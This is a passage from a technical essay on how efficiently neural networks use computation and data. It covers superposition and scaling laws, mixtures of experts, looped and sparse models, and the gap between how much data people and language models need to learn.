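loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first sum penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes interference. In this linear case, a model never lowers its loss by representing more features than it has dimensions. With ReLU and one feature active at full strength, the interference term becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add nothing to the loss, and a negative offset can cancel small positive ones. When five features are arranged in a pentagon, each has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours, which an offset can cancel, and −0.81 with the other two, which adds nothing to the loss.

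The network also arranged features by how often they occurred together, placing those that tend to co-occur at right angles where it could and those that rarely co-occur in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are "noisily simulating" much larger, sparser ones, but they warn that it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

### Interference and the scaling law

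If interference causes much of a language model's error, the scaling law should reflect the geometry of overlapping directions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tested this with a similar toy model with up to 10,240 features, some common and some rare. They adjusted weight decay to control how many features the network represented.

Under weak superposition, the network represented only the most common features, and its loss came from the features it left out. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2, the loss should in theory fall as 1/m^0.2, where m is the network's width, so doubling the width would reduce the loss by only 13%. Under strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss fell as 1/m for a wide range of frequency patterns, so doubling the width halved the loss.

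The 1/m follows from a bound on how far apart a set of directions can be. For ν directions of length one in m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

κ = √((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))),

which approaches 1/√m when ν is much larger than m. The loss depends on squared errors, and the square of 1/√m is 1/m. The same bound holds for the root mean square overlap, so it also shows how little a cleverer arrangement could gain on average. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the minimum is 0.0313, and random directions already achieve 0.0316. Training can still decide which features overlap, but it can hardly reduce the average.

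Liu and colleagues examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the final layer, which converts activations into token probabilities. The mean squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred α = 0.88 ± 0.06.

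The agreement is good, but it doesn't prove that superposition causes the scaling law. Both exponents are about two standard errors below 1. Wider models in these families are also deeper, so the fit can't separate the benefit of width from that of extra layers. Liu and colleagues argue that width and depth should contribute similar amounts if developers choose the proportions well, but they didn't measure the two separately. They also cite an earlier theory that attributes a loss of 1/m to the averaging of many noisy copies of the same computation, although they think it applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

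*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that loss falls inversely with width only above a critical width, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of features active at once. Below it, extra width helps much less. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that at a fixed number of parameters, a wider network has to be shallower. Reducing interference by adding width also takes many more parameters. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew as width to the power of 2.52, so doubling the width took 5.7 times as many.

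### Computing with overlapping features

A network must combine features as well as store them. For example, it can recognize a recipe written in French by combining "is in French" and "is a recipe". The simplest version of this problem is the logical AND, which is true when both of its inputs are true. A direct solution uses one neuron for each AND.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs fewer neurons. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. To find out whether features A and B are both active, a later layer averages the neurons that receive both. Other active features can make some of these neurons fire even when A and B are not both active, but if few features are active, the average stays close to the right answer. For m features, this method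 computes all m(m − 1)/2 pairwise ANDs with a number of neurons that grows as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. With extra layers to correct errors, a deep network of width d can emulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5. Wide networks with random parameters also contain these ANDs, so training may not have to find a precise arrangement of weights.

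Adler and Shavit proved a limit on such savings when the network must be able to compute any chosen set of features. For example, a layer that can rearrange a million features into any order needs a different parameter setting for each of the 1,000,000! possible orders. Its parameters must therefore hold at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured for random text, that takes about 5.1 million parameters, enough to fill a square weight matrix for about 2,300 neurons.

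For m′ output features, their results and the requirement for storage alone are as follows. The formulas omit constant factors.

| Task | Neurons | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Storing features without computing | about log m′ can suffice | not part of the comparison |
| Computing features, minimum | √(m′ log m′) | m′ log m′ |
| Computing pairwise ANDs, Adler and Shavit's design | √m′ · log m′ | m′ log² m′ |

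A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most about n²/log n features, although it can store a number that grows exponentially with n. Doubling the neurons roughly quadruples the number of features the layer can compute and squares the number it can store. These bounds allow for some errors, and the limit on computation applies to any activation function or pattern of connections. But the bounds concern simple logical tasks with few active inputs, and the omitted constants could be large. Trained networks also may not use the efficient designs. Adler and colleagues later found one of the design's techniques in small trained networks, but *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network for the AND problem whose circuits are dense rather than sparse as in the theory.

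The parameters column matters most to the question of waste. Superposition greatly reduces the number of neurons a network needs, but the network still needs at least about one parameter per feature. Adler and Shavit conclude that a network's parameter count is a good estimate of how many features it computes, and that pruning, quantization and distillation must all eventually reach the same limit.

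### Networks with most weights at zero

Training a network with much less superposition is one way to find out what superposition saves. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI to make models easier to understand. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero, and did the same to the biases and token representations. In the sparsest models, only about 1 parameter in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading one concept over many neurons. The team also let only about a quarter of the activations be nonzero.

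The models learned to predict Python code. For 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the team searched for the smallest set of connections that could do each one. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training data. The quotation-mark circuit had nine connections. Two neurons detected the opening quotation mark and its kind, and an attention head copied this information to the end of the string. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in a dense model.

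The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Much of the extra compute is due to the hardware, so this ratio doesn't measure how much superposition saves. The units that do most of an AI chip's arithmetic multiply solid blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save them no work, as with pruning. On Nvidia's H100, these units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and all the others together about 60 trillion. Training was also inefficient, since it left many neurons that never fired. Gao and colleagues expect both to improve but think that sparse networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, because even a purpose-built chip would need extra space to route each weight separately.

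Some overlap remained even in these models, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be inherently useful, or that their networks were still too narrow.

### Whether the overlap is waste

The most direct evidence of waste comes from *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025), in which Kong, Subramanian and colleagues increased the number of neurons without adding nonzero parameters. Their basic task was to evaluate a logical formula with eight clauses, each true if its own four inputs were all true. A network with eight hidden neurons got 78.7% of test cases right. They then split each neuron in two, divided its incoming connections between the halves, and removed enough small weights to keep the number of nonzero parameters constant. After further training, accuracy was 88.7% when they divided the connections at random and 99.4% when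 they kept each clause's inputs together.

By their analysis, doubling the neurons by splitting each one at random reduces the expected number of collisions between two four-input features to about 1/128 of what it was, since a collision remains only if all eight inputs land on the same half. The random split is the better guide to practice, because nobody knows the right grouping for a real task in advance. Wider networks with the same number of nonzero parameters also classified images better. The gains were largest when there were many features per neuron, as expected if interference was the problem. But the networks were small and none was a transformer. *Spectral Superposition* reports that Hollard and colleagues also found that interference limits accuracy in vision models with under 1.5 million parameters, and that a different layer design reduces it.

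Liu and colleagues instead recommend encouraging superposition, because among their toy models of equal width, those with more of it had lower loss. They suggest that nGPT, a transformer design that fixes the lengths of its internal vectors, trains faster partly because it encourages superposition.

The two findings are compatible because they hold different things constant. Overlapping features is better than leaving some out when the number of neurons is fixed, but spreading a fixed number of nonzero parameters over more neurons reduces the overlap. Developers, however, mostly pay for arithmetic on chips that process zeros like any other number. Computing a million ANDs of a million features with one neuron per AND takes only two million nonzero connections, but a dense chip would process a matrix with a trillion entries. Adler and Shavit's design needs around 400 million parameters for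 the same task, ignoring the constant factor. On present hardware, superposition therefore looks more like a sensible way to save computation than a defect, although the small-scale results make it likely that some of the interference is avoidable.

The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of the gain from removing interference. If Liu and colleagues are right that representation and processing contribute about equally to the loss that depends on model size, removing all interference would halve the parameter penalty, A/N^a. Halving A has the same effect as multiplying N by 2^(1/a), which is 7.3 with the re-fitted exponent of 0.348. A developer could then reach the same loss on the same text with 7.3 times fewer parameters and 7.3 times less training compute, a gain of 0.9 orders of magnitude. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that interference can be removed entirely and without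 any trade-off. The bound on overlaps rules out complete removal for a simple linear readout at fixed width.

Extra neurons would help only if their zeros took little compute. Some current chips can skip zeros when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. This at best doubles the speed, and Gao and colleagues usually got a smaller speedup. Skipping whole blocks of parameters, as a mixture of experts does, suits the hardware much better.

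## How many operations each token needs

A dense transformer uses every parameter on every token, which takes about two FLOP per parameter. A dense model with 70 billion parameters therefore uses about 140 billion FLOP to predict "America" after "the United States of", a prediction that a small table of common phrases could also make. It uses the same amount to predict the first digit of the answer to a hard sum. Much of the computation is also irrelevant to the token being predicted, since parameters that store poets' birth dates are used even when the model completes a line of Python.

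Designers can increase a model's parameters and its operations independently. They can add parameters that most tokens skip, or use the same parameters several times. *Parameters vs FLOPs*, a 2025 Apple study by Abnar, Shah and colleagues, describes mixtures of experts as a way to get "FLOP-free parameters" and longer reasoning at run time as a way to get "parameter-free-FLOPs".

### Routing tokens to experts

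Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. A mixture of experts replaces each large block with many smaller ones, the experts, and adds a router. The router is a small matrix that computes a score for each expert from the token's current representation x. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest scores and adds their outputs, weighted by those scores:

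output = sum over the chosen experts i of scoreᵢ(x) · expertᵢ(x).

Small 4, a model from the French AI company Mistral, has 128 experts and uses 4 of them for each token. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose 4 experts from 128, and the router chooses again in every layer.

Mistral's largest model, Large 4, has 1.05 trillion parameters. Mistral (2026) lists 52 billion of them as active for each token in the released version; Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026) reports that the documentation listed 49 billion at the October preview. At two FLOP per active parameter, the released model needs about 104 billion FLOP per token. A dense model of the same size would need 2.1 trillion, about 20 times as much. The previous model, Large 3, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active (Mistral, 2025). From Large 3 to Large 4, total size grew by 56% and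 operations per token grew by 27%.

Routing avoids computing with irrelevant parameters, but it doesn't use less compute on easy tokens, because the usual design runs the same number of experts for every token.

Without a correction, training tends to favour a few experts. An expert that starts slightly better receives more tokens, learns more and then gets higher scores, while others learn almost nothing. Uneven use also wastes time when the experts are on different chips, because the chips with unpopular experts wait for the busiest one. The standard remedy adds a penalty to the training loss when the router distributes tokens unevenly. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) instead gives each expert an adjustable bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing. An overused expert with a score of 0.60 and a bias of −0.05 totals 0.55, so it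 loses to an underused one with a score of 0.57 and a bias of +0.02, which totals 0.59.

### How much sparsity saves

Abnar and colleagues trained mixtures of experts with different shares of inactive experts and compared them at equal training compute. With no limit on total parameters, loss kept falling as the share of inactive experts rose, at every compute budget they tried. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same budget covered more training text. When total parameters were fixed, smaller models did best with an intermediate share of inactive experts. This share kept enough experts active to process each token well, but few enough that the budget still covered sufficient text.

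For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at Ant Group and calculated how much more compute a dense model needed than a sparse one to reach the same loss. They then tested the resulting formula on a sparse model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active. It was trained on the same trillion tokens as a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, and it reached a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on benchmarks with about a seventh of the compute.

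With their fitted constants, and the best size of expert, the formula for a training budget of 10^22 FLOP simplifies to

saving = (A + 0.0163)^(−0.65),

where A is the share of experts active for each token. (This reads the formula's logarithms as base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, which reproduces the predicted sevenfold saving.)

| Share of experts active | Predicted saving in training compute |
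|---|---|
| 25% | 2.4 times |
| 12.5% | 3.6 times |
| 6.25% | 5.2 times |
| 3.1% | 7.2 times |
| 0.8% | 11 times |
| Approaching zero | 14 times |

The constant 0.0163 makes the saving level off. Once the active share is well below 1.6%, adding more experts changes little. One likely reason is that each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. With 3% of experts active, the average expert receives about 30 billion of a trillion training tokens, and doubling the number of experts halves that.

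Large 4 activates about 5% of its parameters, the same share as Tian and colleagues' test model. If the formula holds, developers have already taken most of this gain, and at 10^22 FLOP even the sparsest possible design would save only about another factor of two (0.3 orders of magnitude).

The formula also implies that the saving from mixtures of experts grows with scale. At 3.1% active, it grows by about 26% with every tenfold increase in training compute. Extrapolated to 10^26 FLOP, the saving at 3.1% reaches 18-fold, and the remaining gain from extreme sparsity rises to a little under threefold. But most of the runs behind the formula used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and earlier work by Clark and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as models grow. According to Abnar and colleagues, Ludziejewski and colleagues later attributed that finding partly to Clark's team having trained every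 model on the same amount of text.

Mixtures of experts save compute but need more training data. Under Tian and colleagues' formulas for the best use of a compute budget, a mixture of experts with about 8% of its experts active should be trained on 1.8 times as much text as a dense model at 10^22 FLOP.

Sparse models also have a weakness that loss doesn't show. Abnar and colleagues found that sparse and dense models with equal loss did about equally well on tests of world knowledge, common sense and language understanding, but the sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. They suspect that reading comprehension tasks depend more on computation per token than on stored knowledge, but they didn't establish this. They also cite a study by Jelassi and colleagues, in which adding experts kept improving memorization while reasoning levelled off.

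### The cost in memory and communication

A mixture of experts has to keep all its parameters in memory, because the next token may need any of them. Tian and colleagues' test model used a seventh of the dense model's compute but had nearly three times as many parameters to store. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes even when compressed to 4 bits per parameter, and needs four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 data-centre chips. A dense model with 52 billion parameters would take up roughly 26 gigabytes at the same precision.

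The problem remains when a model serves many users at once. Suppose a model has 128 experts in each layer, uses 4 of them for each token, and processes 100 tokens together. If the router chose experts at random, the tokens would need about 96% of the experts in each layer. The chips would read nearly all the parameters from memory, but each expert would process only about three tokens. A dense layer would use each parameter it read for all 100 tokens. Sparse models therefore need very large batches to keep the chips' arithmetic units busy.

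When experts are spread over many chips, each expert layer must also send every token's representation to the chips that hold its experts, then send the results back. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, combined a scaling law with a model of the time this takes to find how much sparsity is worthwhile on a real cluster. By the scaling law alone, the best design for a budget of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP was the sparsest in its range, with 98.5% of parameters inactive. But on four servers with B200 chips, designs with more than 96% of parameters inactive were too slow to complete that many operations in the five days available.

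Sarkar and colleagues then gave each design only as much text as the cluster could process in five days. The best design was now less sparse, with a predicted loss 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest design's. By the re-fitted Chinchilla law, an improvement of this size at that budget would otherwise take about 1.6 times the compute. Training runs of models with up to 250 billion parameters confirmed that the ranking of designs changes when they are compared by hardware time instead of FLOP. The 96% boundary applies to this cluster, and faster connections between chips would move it, but a saving calculated from FLOP alone still overstates what a developer gains.

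### Lookup tables, attention and spikes

A lookup table is the extreme case of routing. In a conditional memory, the model uses the current token or the last few tokens as an address, fetches the stored numbers at that address and adds them to its representation. This takes almost no arithmetic however large the table is. Every language model already has a simple version, the input table that converts each token into a list of numbers. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) counts no operations for this table, though it holds a third of the 58 million parameters in the paper's smallest network. Larger tables could store common phrases and names in the same way, but a fixed address can't take much context into account.

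The rule of two FLOP per parameter leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare each new token with all earlier ones. For a model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048, these comparisons take about 200,000 FLOP per earlier token. If the model has 1.4 billion parameters, they take as many FLOP as everything else once the text reaches about 14,000 tokens, and 70 times as many at a million tokens. Sparse attention compares each new token with only a selection of earlier ones. Selecting 2,000 of the million would cut the FLOP for comparisons 500-fold, not counting the work of finding the right ones.

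Saunders and colleagues tested a more drastic step, removing attention entirely. The design they tested, RWKV, condenses the preceding text into a running summary of fixed size. At every budget they tried, its loss was 0.15 to 0.17 nats higher than a transformer's. Their passages were only 1,024 tokens long, too short to show the design's main advantage.

The same team also tested spiking networks, which imitate the brain's sparse activity. Each neuron either fires or stays silent, and suitable hardware could skip the silent ones. Spiking added 0.34 nats to RWKV's loss at the smallest budget and 0.23 nats at the largest, 10^19 FLOP. By interpolation, a non-spiking RWKV network would have needed about a quarter of that largest budget to match the spiking network's loss. The share of neurons that fired rose towards 36% during training, so skipping the rest would avoid at most about two-thirds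 of the operations. The gap in loss may keep shrinking with scale, but even the largest budget was tens of thousands of times smaller than Chinchilla's.

### Looped models

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two looped models, called Ouro, that normally pass each token through their layers four times. The models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. On most benchmarks, they matched dense models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

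The smaller Ouro scored 78.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 72.9% for Qwen3-4B, a dense model from Alibaba. On MMLU, which depends more on factual knowledge, it scored lower, at 67.4% to Qwen3-4B's 73.2%. The comparison isn't controlled, because the models were trained on different text. Ouro's later training included a lot of mathematics and worked solutions, but Qwen3-4B had trained on nearly five times as many tokens.

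Looping saves memory but not operations. Four passes through 1.4 billion parameters take about 11 billion FLOP per token, whereas a dense model with 4 billion parameters takes 8 billion.

Zhu and colleagues ran controlled experiments to find where the benefit of looping comes from. They first repeated Allen-Zhu and Li's test with invented biographies, on networks with 1 to 40 million parameters. Looped and ordinary networks both stored about 2 bits per parameter. Running a layer again lets the network use what its parameters contain again, but it doesn't add space to store more facts.

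The second experiment tested calculation. The networks had to work out nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23) and give the answer immediately, without writing down any intermediate results. On the hardest version, with up to 24 operations, the results were:

| Network | Layer passes per token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, used once | 2 | 7.5% |
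| 2 layers, used six times | 12 | 78.0% |
| 3 layers, used four times | 12 | 92.2% |
| 12 different layers, used once | 12 | 34.8% |

The last three networks perform about the same number of operations, so looping did more than add computation. It probably helped because a nested expression requires the same rules repeatedly. A looped network can learn the rules once and apply them on every pass, whereas a network with 12 different layers has to learn them separately in each layer that needs them. But six layers used twice did no better than 12 different layers on the hardest version, and did worse on the two easier ones.

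Looped models can also use fewer operations on easy tokens. Ouro has a gate that estimates after each pass whether another would help. The smaller Ouro model scored 41% on MMLU after one pass, 60% after two, 66.7% after three and 67.5% after four. When the gate controlled when to stop, the model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 passes. That is between one and two points below its four-pass score, with more than a third fewer operations.

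Adding more passes doesn't keep improving the model's accuracy. With eight passes, twice the number used for most of its training, its MMLU score fell to 64.5%. Zhu and colleagues had started training with eight passes but reduced them to four because the loss became unstable. Looping also multiplies the intermediate results that a model stores for earlier tokens. Storing only the last pass's results while generating text removed this fourfold overhead. This barely changed the model's GSM8K score and lowered its score on a harder mathematics test by two points.

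### Reasoning at run time

A model can also reuse its parameters by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, because each token takes another full pass through the network. A dense model with N parameters uses about 2NT FLOP to write T tokens, excluding attention. By this estimate, a model with 4 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses 8 × 10^13 FLOP, as much as a model with 80 billion parameters that writes a 500-token answer.

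Writing out intermediate steps helps because a network has a fixed number of layers. When a calculation needs more consecutive steps than one pass can perform, the model can keep partial results in the text it writes. Like looping, this uses more operations in place of more parameters, and it cannot supply facts that the model never stored. The extra operations are needed at every use instead of during training, so a longer chain of reasoning is worthwhile for a rare, difficult question but not for millions of simple requests.

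Run-time reasoning may also compensate for how little computation a sparse model does per token, because the model can write more tokens. Abnar and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps helped sparse mixtures of experts more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

Operations per token alone therefore no longer determine how much computation an answer takes. Lautier reports that Large 4 came within one point of GLM-5.3, a rival open-weight model, on an index of programming tasks while using 47% fewer tokens per task. If both models used the same number of operations per token, that would nearly halve the computation.

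Ouro still needed to loop when it reasoned in writing. After training to reason this way, the smaller model solved 72% of a set of olympiad questions with four passes per token, but only 2% with one. This doesn't show that reasoning requires loops, because the model had learned to reason with four passes, and ordinary transformers reason well in writing without looping.

### Small recursive models on puzzles

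Puzzles are the most favourable case for reusing parameters, because they require little knowledge and many steps. The tables for addition and multiplication modulo 23 have 1,058 entries and contain about 4,800 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, about 2,400 parameters could hold them. The hard part is applying the tables in the right order up to 24 times, which is why two layers used six times could do better than 12 different layers.

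Companies have begun to apply similar ideas to harder puzzles. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* describes Pathway's BDH-CQ, a model that reasons without putting its steps into words. Pathway's researchers tested it on ARC-AGI, a 2019 benchmark that requires inferring a rule from examples, such as how a series of shapes rotates. They say it costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. This is the developer's own claim about one kind of puzzle, and a lower running cost doesn't show how many parameters the task needs.

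Results like these are weak evidence that a small network could replace a large language model. In the arithmetic experiment, looping made up for a sixfold reduction in layers, but every test question followed the same few rules as the training questions. On broad benchmarks, Zhu and colleagues reported that looping reduced the number of parameters needed by only two- to threefold, and Ouro used more operations per token to achieve this.

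## How much data models need compared with people

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so halving either one saves the same amount of compute. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model, which suggests that much larger savings are possible. How much this comparison can tell us about the limits of software depends on how much of the difference is real, and on whether a network could close it without using more computation.

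### The size of the gap

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, estimates in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, "close to a million fold" more. He argues that recent progress came mainly from broader and better training data, and that models may not have become much better at learning from a given amount.

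Someone who hears or reads 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day takes in 210 million words by age 18, or about 270 million tokens at a typical 1.3 tokens per word. Home recordings suggest a somewhat lower rate. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of eight infants over a median of 960 days and transcribed 6 to 27 million words per child. At that rate, a child would hear roughly 40 to 185 million words by age 18, not counting reading or anything said outside the home.

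A millionfold gap is at the high end, since it would require 200 trillion training tokens. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens are 75,000 times the human figure, and Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion are 200,000 times. Earlier estimates were lower still. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) put the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, and *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) put it at four or five. The gap has grown since then partly because developers have collected more text, while the amount children hear has stayed the same.

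These ratios also compare learners who end up knowing different things. A frontier model has absorbed law, medicine and dozens of languages, which no person has. Comparing the data needed for the same skill would be more informative. Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, does this for early speech in Wilkins (2026), *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. Toddlers begin to produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2, a language model from 2019, produces nonsense when trained on 30 million words.

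Patel's other examples are physical skills, such as driving. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, though Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* mentions a legal minimum of 50 supervised hours in Florida. Patel argues that even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training data, Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much to develop self-driving cars.

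That is roughly true of Tesla but not of Waymo. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is 330 million hours, or 3,800 times the waking life of a 16-year-old. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, which at the same speed is 76 times that waking life. Neither figure measures training data well, because a company doesn't have to train on every mile, and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

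A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations recorded this way, and systems trained on them still can't do complex, open-ended tasks. But the person already knows how objects behave and how to use a hand.

### What larger networks could save

Patel argues that the brain's size alone does not explain why people learn from less data than neural networks. Larger networks learn more from each token, and the brain is larger than any current network. Patel compares its roughly 100 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons) with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. But under the Chinchilla scaling law, Patel says, even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

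The calculation is short. When a developer has split the compute budget in the best way, aA/N^a = bB/D^b, so the parameter and data penalties together equal (1 + b/a) · B/D^b. Unlimited parameters remove the parameter penalty. The data penalty can then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a before the loss returns to its old value, and since this penalty shrinks as 1/D^b, the amount of data needed falls by a factor of

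(1 + b/a)^(1/b).

With the published constants this is 8.5, and with the later re-fit it is 7.1. Most of the saving comes early:

| Parameters, relative to the best size for the compute budget | Data saving, published constants | Data saving, re-fitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times | 6.0 times | 5.3 times |
| Unlimited | 8.5 times | 7.1 times |

A network with 100 trillion parameters would be 20 times the size of Patel's frontier model and, on the re-fitted constants, would need about a quarter as much text. Saving data this way also increases the compute needed for training. With 100 times the parameters and 5.3 times less text, training takes 19 times as much compute.

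The result depends on starting from a network with the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, which is 20 to 1. Patel's figures of 100 trillion tokens and 5 trillion parameters fit that ratio. But developers train many smaller models on far more text per parameter, and for those models a larger network would reduce the data needed by much more. By the re-fitted law, a network of unlimited size could match the loss of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with only 90 billion tokens, about 170 times fewer than Llama 3 was trained on. Some of the gap between people and small models therefore exists because developers keep those models small to make them cheap to run. But 90 billion tokens is still 450 times what a person takes in.

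The calculation also assumes that the law holds far beyond the networks used to fit it, and that the network sees each token once under the training method of 2022. It also holds the loss constant, but language models of 2022 already predicted the next token better than people can, so human competence must rest on something other than a low loss. Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models. The calculation supports that for one training recipe, but it doesn't show how much a neural network could learn from 200 million tokens by some other method.

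### Evolution and the genome

Another view is that evolution has already trained people, so they start with a great deal of knowledge and a newborn should be compared with a pre-trained network. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold that much knowledge. He says it is 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes.

His figure for the genome is too high. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to store. That makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. Storing just one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 17,000 times as much. The genome therefore cannot contain a trained brain, and most of what an adult knows must come from experience.

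The genome can contain short rules that help the brain learn more from the same experience. In image recognition, a few lines of code can make a network use the same edge detector at every position in an image. The network then doesn't have to learn that detector thousands of times, and the amount of data this saves has little to do with the length of the code. Evolution may have found comparable rules for how the brain is wired and what it should attend to. Patel thinks the better analogy is that evolution chose the settings and the training objective, while each brain does its own learning. He cites the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who considers the objectives the more important discovery.

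Curiosity is the best-tested candidate. In some Atari games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player scores nothing until it has made a long series of correct moves, and a program that explores at random almost never gets there. Adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations helped the program Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of a common test. Such a drive is simple to write down, but others may be harder to rediscover. Natural selection tuned them over hundreds of millions of years, with each trial lasting a whole lifetime, and developers would have to use computation on some substitute for that search.

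### Sensory experience

Children also see, touch and move, and they learn much of what a word means before they hear it. Counting this experience as data changes the comparison, but nobody knows how to count it. Patel allows for the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. An estimate based on the optic nerve is far higher. The eyes send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information a second, which comes to 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million waking seconds of a 12-year-old's life. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information each, holds 1.6 × 10^14 bits, a fifteenth as much. Most of the visual information is repetitive, though, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next.

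Patel argues that the additional billions of sensory tokens can't be what makes people learn so well, because people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but weaker evidence against sensory experience as a whole, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks with people. Patel also says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no measurement, and a child in a signing household sees language all day.

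One experiment suggests that the sensory stream doesn't explain why people need less data than models. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Stanford used 863 hours of video from cameras worn by infants to train two standard types of vision-language model, which learn to match pictures with words. Both types scored near chance when tested on connecting nouns, adjectives and simple sentences to the right images. When the team trained the same designs on a similar number of captioned photographs, the models came close to an off-the-shelf model trained on web-scale data.

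The difference is in how well the words fit the pictures. Lin and colleagues measured this by comparing true pairs of picture and text with shuffled ones. A score of 0 means that the true pairs match no better than the shuffled ones. The captioned photographs scored 0.92, instructional videos 0.19 and the infants' recordings 0.01. Parents seldom describe what the child is looking at. Children learn from this material anyway, and current methods don't, so sensory data alone does not explain the gap. The test was somewhat harsh, since 863 hours is only about ten weeks of waking life.

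### Earlier learning and learning from the prompt

A teenager who starts driving lessons already understands roads, speed and other people's intentions, so the 20 hours are more like the brief additional training that developers give a finished model than like training from random parameters. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much such background knowledge matters. They redrew a simple video game so that ladders, monsters and keys no longer looked like what they were. With the main visual cues hidden, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2, and their exploration became almost random. Most of these changes hardly affected a curiosity-driven learning program, tested on a smaller game, because it started without such knowledge.

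Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and brain-like AI, agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's whole driving record. He suggests a fairer comparison would give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then 30 hours in a car. No known program would then drive like a person. Byrnes argues that if such a program existed, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

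One objection is that the network has to fit in the car, which limits its size. One current Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or about 1/3,000 of the number of synapses in the brain. Small networks need disproportionately more data, as the calculation for Llama 3 illustrates. Byrnes doesn't think size explains the failure, but nobody has run the experiment with a brain-sized network. His example is persuasive evidence that current methods lack something even when experience is equal. It doesn't show how much data the missing part would save, or how much computation it would take.

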